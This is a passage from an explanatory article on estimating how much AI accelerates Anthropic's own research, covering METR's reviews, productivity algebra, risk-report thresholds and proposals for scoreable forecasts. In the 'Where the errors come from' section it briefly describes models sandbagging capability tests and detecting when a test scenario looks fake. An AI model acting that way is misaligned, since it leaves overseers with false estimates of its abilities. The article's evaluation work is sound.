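One of the five never gave a direct answer to the question. According to METR, Anthropic counted that missing response as a no.

METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, and it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. That conclusion was probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for it. METR relied mostly on outside evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research.

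### Eight times the code

Even an accurate answer about a single task is weak evidence of the company's progress. "Because 8 ≈ e²", Kwa's note on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, shows how much smaller the speed-up in a company's progress can be than the speed-up on individual tasks.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, as Kwa assumes, the simplest model gives a 2.8-fold rise in a researcher's total output. A natural objection is that this depends on how well extra code can replace other work, such as thinking or planning experiments. Kwa finds that it hardly matters, because researchers adjust how they spend their time:

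- If code is a poor replacement for other work, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, researchers cut coding to 17 per cent of their time. To produce eight times the code, they must be coding 23 times as fast. The time they save goes into other work, and total output rises 2.75 times.
- If code is a good replacement, with a σ of 2, they spend 83 per cent of their time on it. They need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and total output rises 2.9 times.

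The title comes from a coincidence in the algebra. When σ is near 1, its effect on the estimate is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the factor by which code output has grown. This expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, so the effect is close to zero when output has grown eightfold. If output grew to 30 or 50 times its old level, σ would matter a great deal.

Kwa's assumptions about the code are less certain. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. At the middle of that range, eight times as many lines amounts to only about 4.4 times as much useful code. If AI also helps less with the most important code, a researcher's output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1.

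Some of the code AI writes may be worth very little. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have made by hand, like a diagram of every task in a project. If AI writes such code 20 times as fast but the code is worth a twentieth as much, an hour spent on it produces no more value than an hour of ordinary coding. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that figures for "work acceleration" and the share of work done by AI are both close to useless because AI changes what work a company does.

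The last step is to estimate how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up the whole company's R&D. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the pace of R&D rises with the 0.55 power of research labour when compute stays the same. Eight times the code, which translates to a 2.8-fold gain in research labour, would then make R&D about 1.8 times as fast, before any discount for wordy or trivial code.

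The same formula gives almost four times the old pace for the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October, twice what METR found. According to Brinsa, the 12-fold figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The formula may also be too generous, because it implies that a 3.5-fold gain in labour would double the pace, while other estimates in the previous section ranged from about five-fold to Anthropic's 40-fold. With a range that wide, even a perfect survey of researchers' productivity would leave the company's overall speed-up very uncertain.

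### A speed-up just below two

Anthropic had to make this kind of estimate for its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, it estimated a speed-up of less than 2x, though SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before.

Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

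METR was right about the wording. Suppose a speed-up is estimated at 1.97 with a standard error of 20 per cent, which would be small for this subject. The chance that the true value is above the threshold of 2 is then about 47 per cent. Reporting only that the speed-up is below the threshold would hide the fact that it is almost as likely to be above it.

METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. The two organisations disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic could be confident that its models were still below the threshold.

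Estimates of progress also depend on the indicator used. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses an unreleased system called Model 2, which was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work. A company that tracked only the index might miss progress in the abilities that matter most for a takeoff.

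### Where the errors come from

The most basic problem is that a company has no record of how fast it would have progressed without AI. Anthropic can compare its pace in 2026 with its pace in 2024, but it also hired people, bought chips and changed its training methods in between. Even with honest reporting, only an experiment that withheld AI from some of the work could separate out AI's effect, and METR's trials show how hard such experiments have become.

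AI models also rate AI's work, as in Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research. If the model doing the rating always overrates AI's work somewhat, the estimates will be too high, but their trend may still be right. The trend could also be wrong if Anthropic switches to a newer model between surveys. People outside the companies also rely on AI to check work, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics in "Because 8 ≈ e²" but no second person did.

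Models could make progress look slower than it is by performing below their ability on capability tests. METR's researchers report that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often by detecting that a scenario looks fake.

Commercial interest can push estimates up or down. A company that sells AI to other businesses benefits if investors believe its own staff work several times as fast, but it benefits from a lower figure if a doubling would commit it to costly precautions. Even when everyone involved is honest, following up only the alarming answers, as Anthropic did in its February survey, can shift a result.

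Withholding evidence stops other people from finding mistakes in the company's estimate, though it doesn't make the estimate less accurate. Delay has a similar effect. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, the date the report covers.

Finally, modest measurement errors can reverse the forecast. Most estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are close to 1. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. When software efficiency triples each year, r is 1.2 if research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, but 0.88 if it grows 3.5-fold. As AI does more of the research, measuring effort requires estimating how much AI contributes, and Anthropic staff's estimates of their output with AI ranged from 1.3 to 8 times normal.

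Overestimating AI's help also has two opposite effects on the forecast. It makes better AI look more useful for research, which strengthens the case for an explosion. But if analysts count that help as research effort, it makes each unit of effort look less productive, which lowers the estimate of r. Correcting only one of these errors could make the forecast less accurate.

### What outside access can fix

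Outside evaluators gained much better access during 2026. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's May review. It could also veto publication of October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on the company's internal report. For the eleven-week study that ended in October, METR kept control of its conclusions, though Anthropic could still redact the evidence.

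Access seems to have changed the views of METR's team and Greenblatt. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is a good reason to want the same access at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

But access to the data doesn't show how fast progress would have been without AI. METR says that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it. Having a second team analyze the same data separately would show how much the answer depends on judgement, which would be more informative than a longer report from the first team.

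### Definitions that stay put

Fixed definitions would prevent some of the confusion, but Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds in the August report. Mowshowitz considers the new wording on automated R&D acceptable but harder to understand. He expects any leading company to change a threshold once a model that seems harmless has crossed it.

Vague definitions make even a dated forecast hard to score. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has now begun, and two people who agreed on what today's models can do could still disagree about whether those models count as "powerful AI".

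No definition can stay fixed forever, because models reach the maximum score on tests and jobs change. When a company replaces a measure, it could report the old and new versions together for a year, so that readers can tell a change in AI from a change in the measure.

### Forecasts that someone can score

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes some observers who see AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation and others who see it as an ordinary extension of software tools. To find out who is right, the two groups would have to name something on which their predictions for the next year or two differ.

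When METR presented its pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, it wrote that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. It could take ten years to learn that such a forecast was wrong, so earlier checkpoints are needed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes a simple extrapolation in which the revenue of leading AI companies grows from about $20 billion to $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031. The assumed growth rate of 4.1-fold a year implies revenue of about $82 billion by the end of 2026, which anyone can check. If that figure proved correct, it would support the revenue trend, but it would be much weaker evidence about what AI can do.

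The most prominent forecast that people can now begin to check is the pace of progress in the *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz considers a doubled pace in October 2026 several months ahead of the scenario, which counts in its favour because many people had thought it far too aggressive. But METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were only about 1.3 times the earlier one, and in that case progress might be behind the scenario. Early success also can't confirm the later part of the scenario, in which AI research becomes many times faster, because that depends on bottlenecks that a doubling barely tests.

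METR's survey forecast of 2.5× for March 2027 can be checked even sooner. But if METR checks it by repeating the same question, it will learn only whether people correctly predicted their own future opinions.

AI companies are in the best position to build a track record of forecasts. The internal data that Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's scores and other measures. If a company released four models a year and registered 20 such forecasts with an outside body before each one, it would have 80 results a year to check, although errors for the same model would tend to go in the same direction. A company whose forecasts were repeatedly wrong would have a strong reason to widen its estimates. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence that its estimates were sound, because a method that predicts the next model well during steady progress could fail just as the feedback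 became strong.

### Reporting the same things each time

Standard reporting would make these estimates easier to calibrate. METR's May review recommended larger surveys that use neutral wording, accept any percentage as an answer, and report how much experience each respondent had with the model. It also suggested that Anthropic consider tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which enthusiasm is less likely to bias. Companies could also report when most employees first got access to each model, since a model may be helping with research long before the public hears of it.

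Publishing ranges instead of yes-or-no verdicts would help most. A company could report that its pace was between 1.3 and 3 times the old one, with a best guess of 2, and state in advance which precautions it would take at each level. It could then begin the easier precautions before it was sure it had reached the relevant level.
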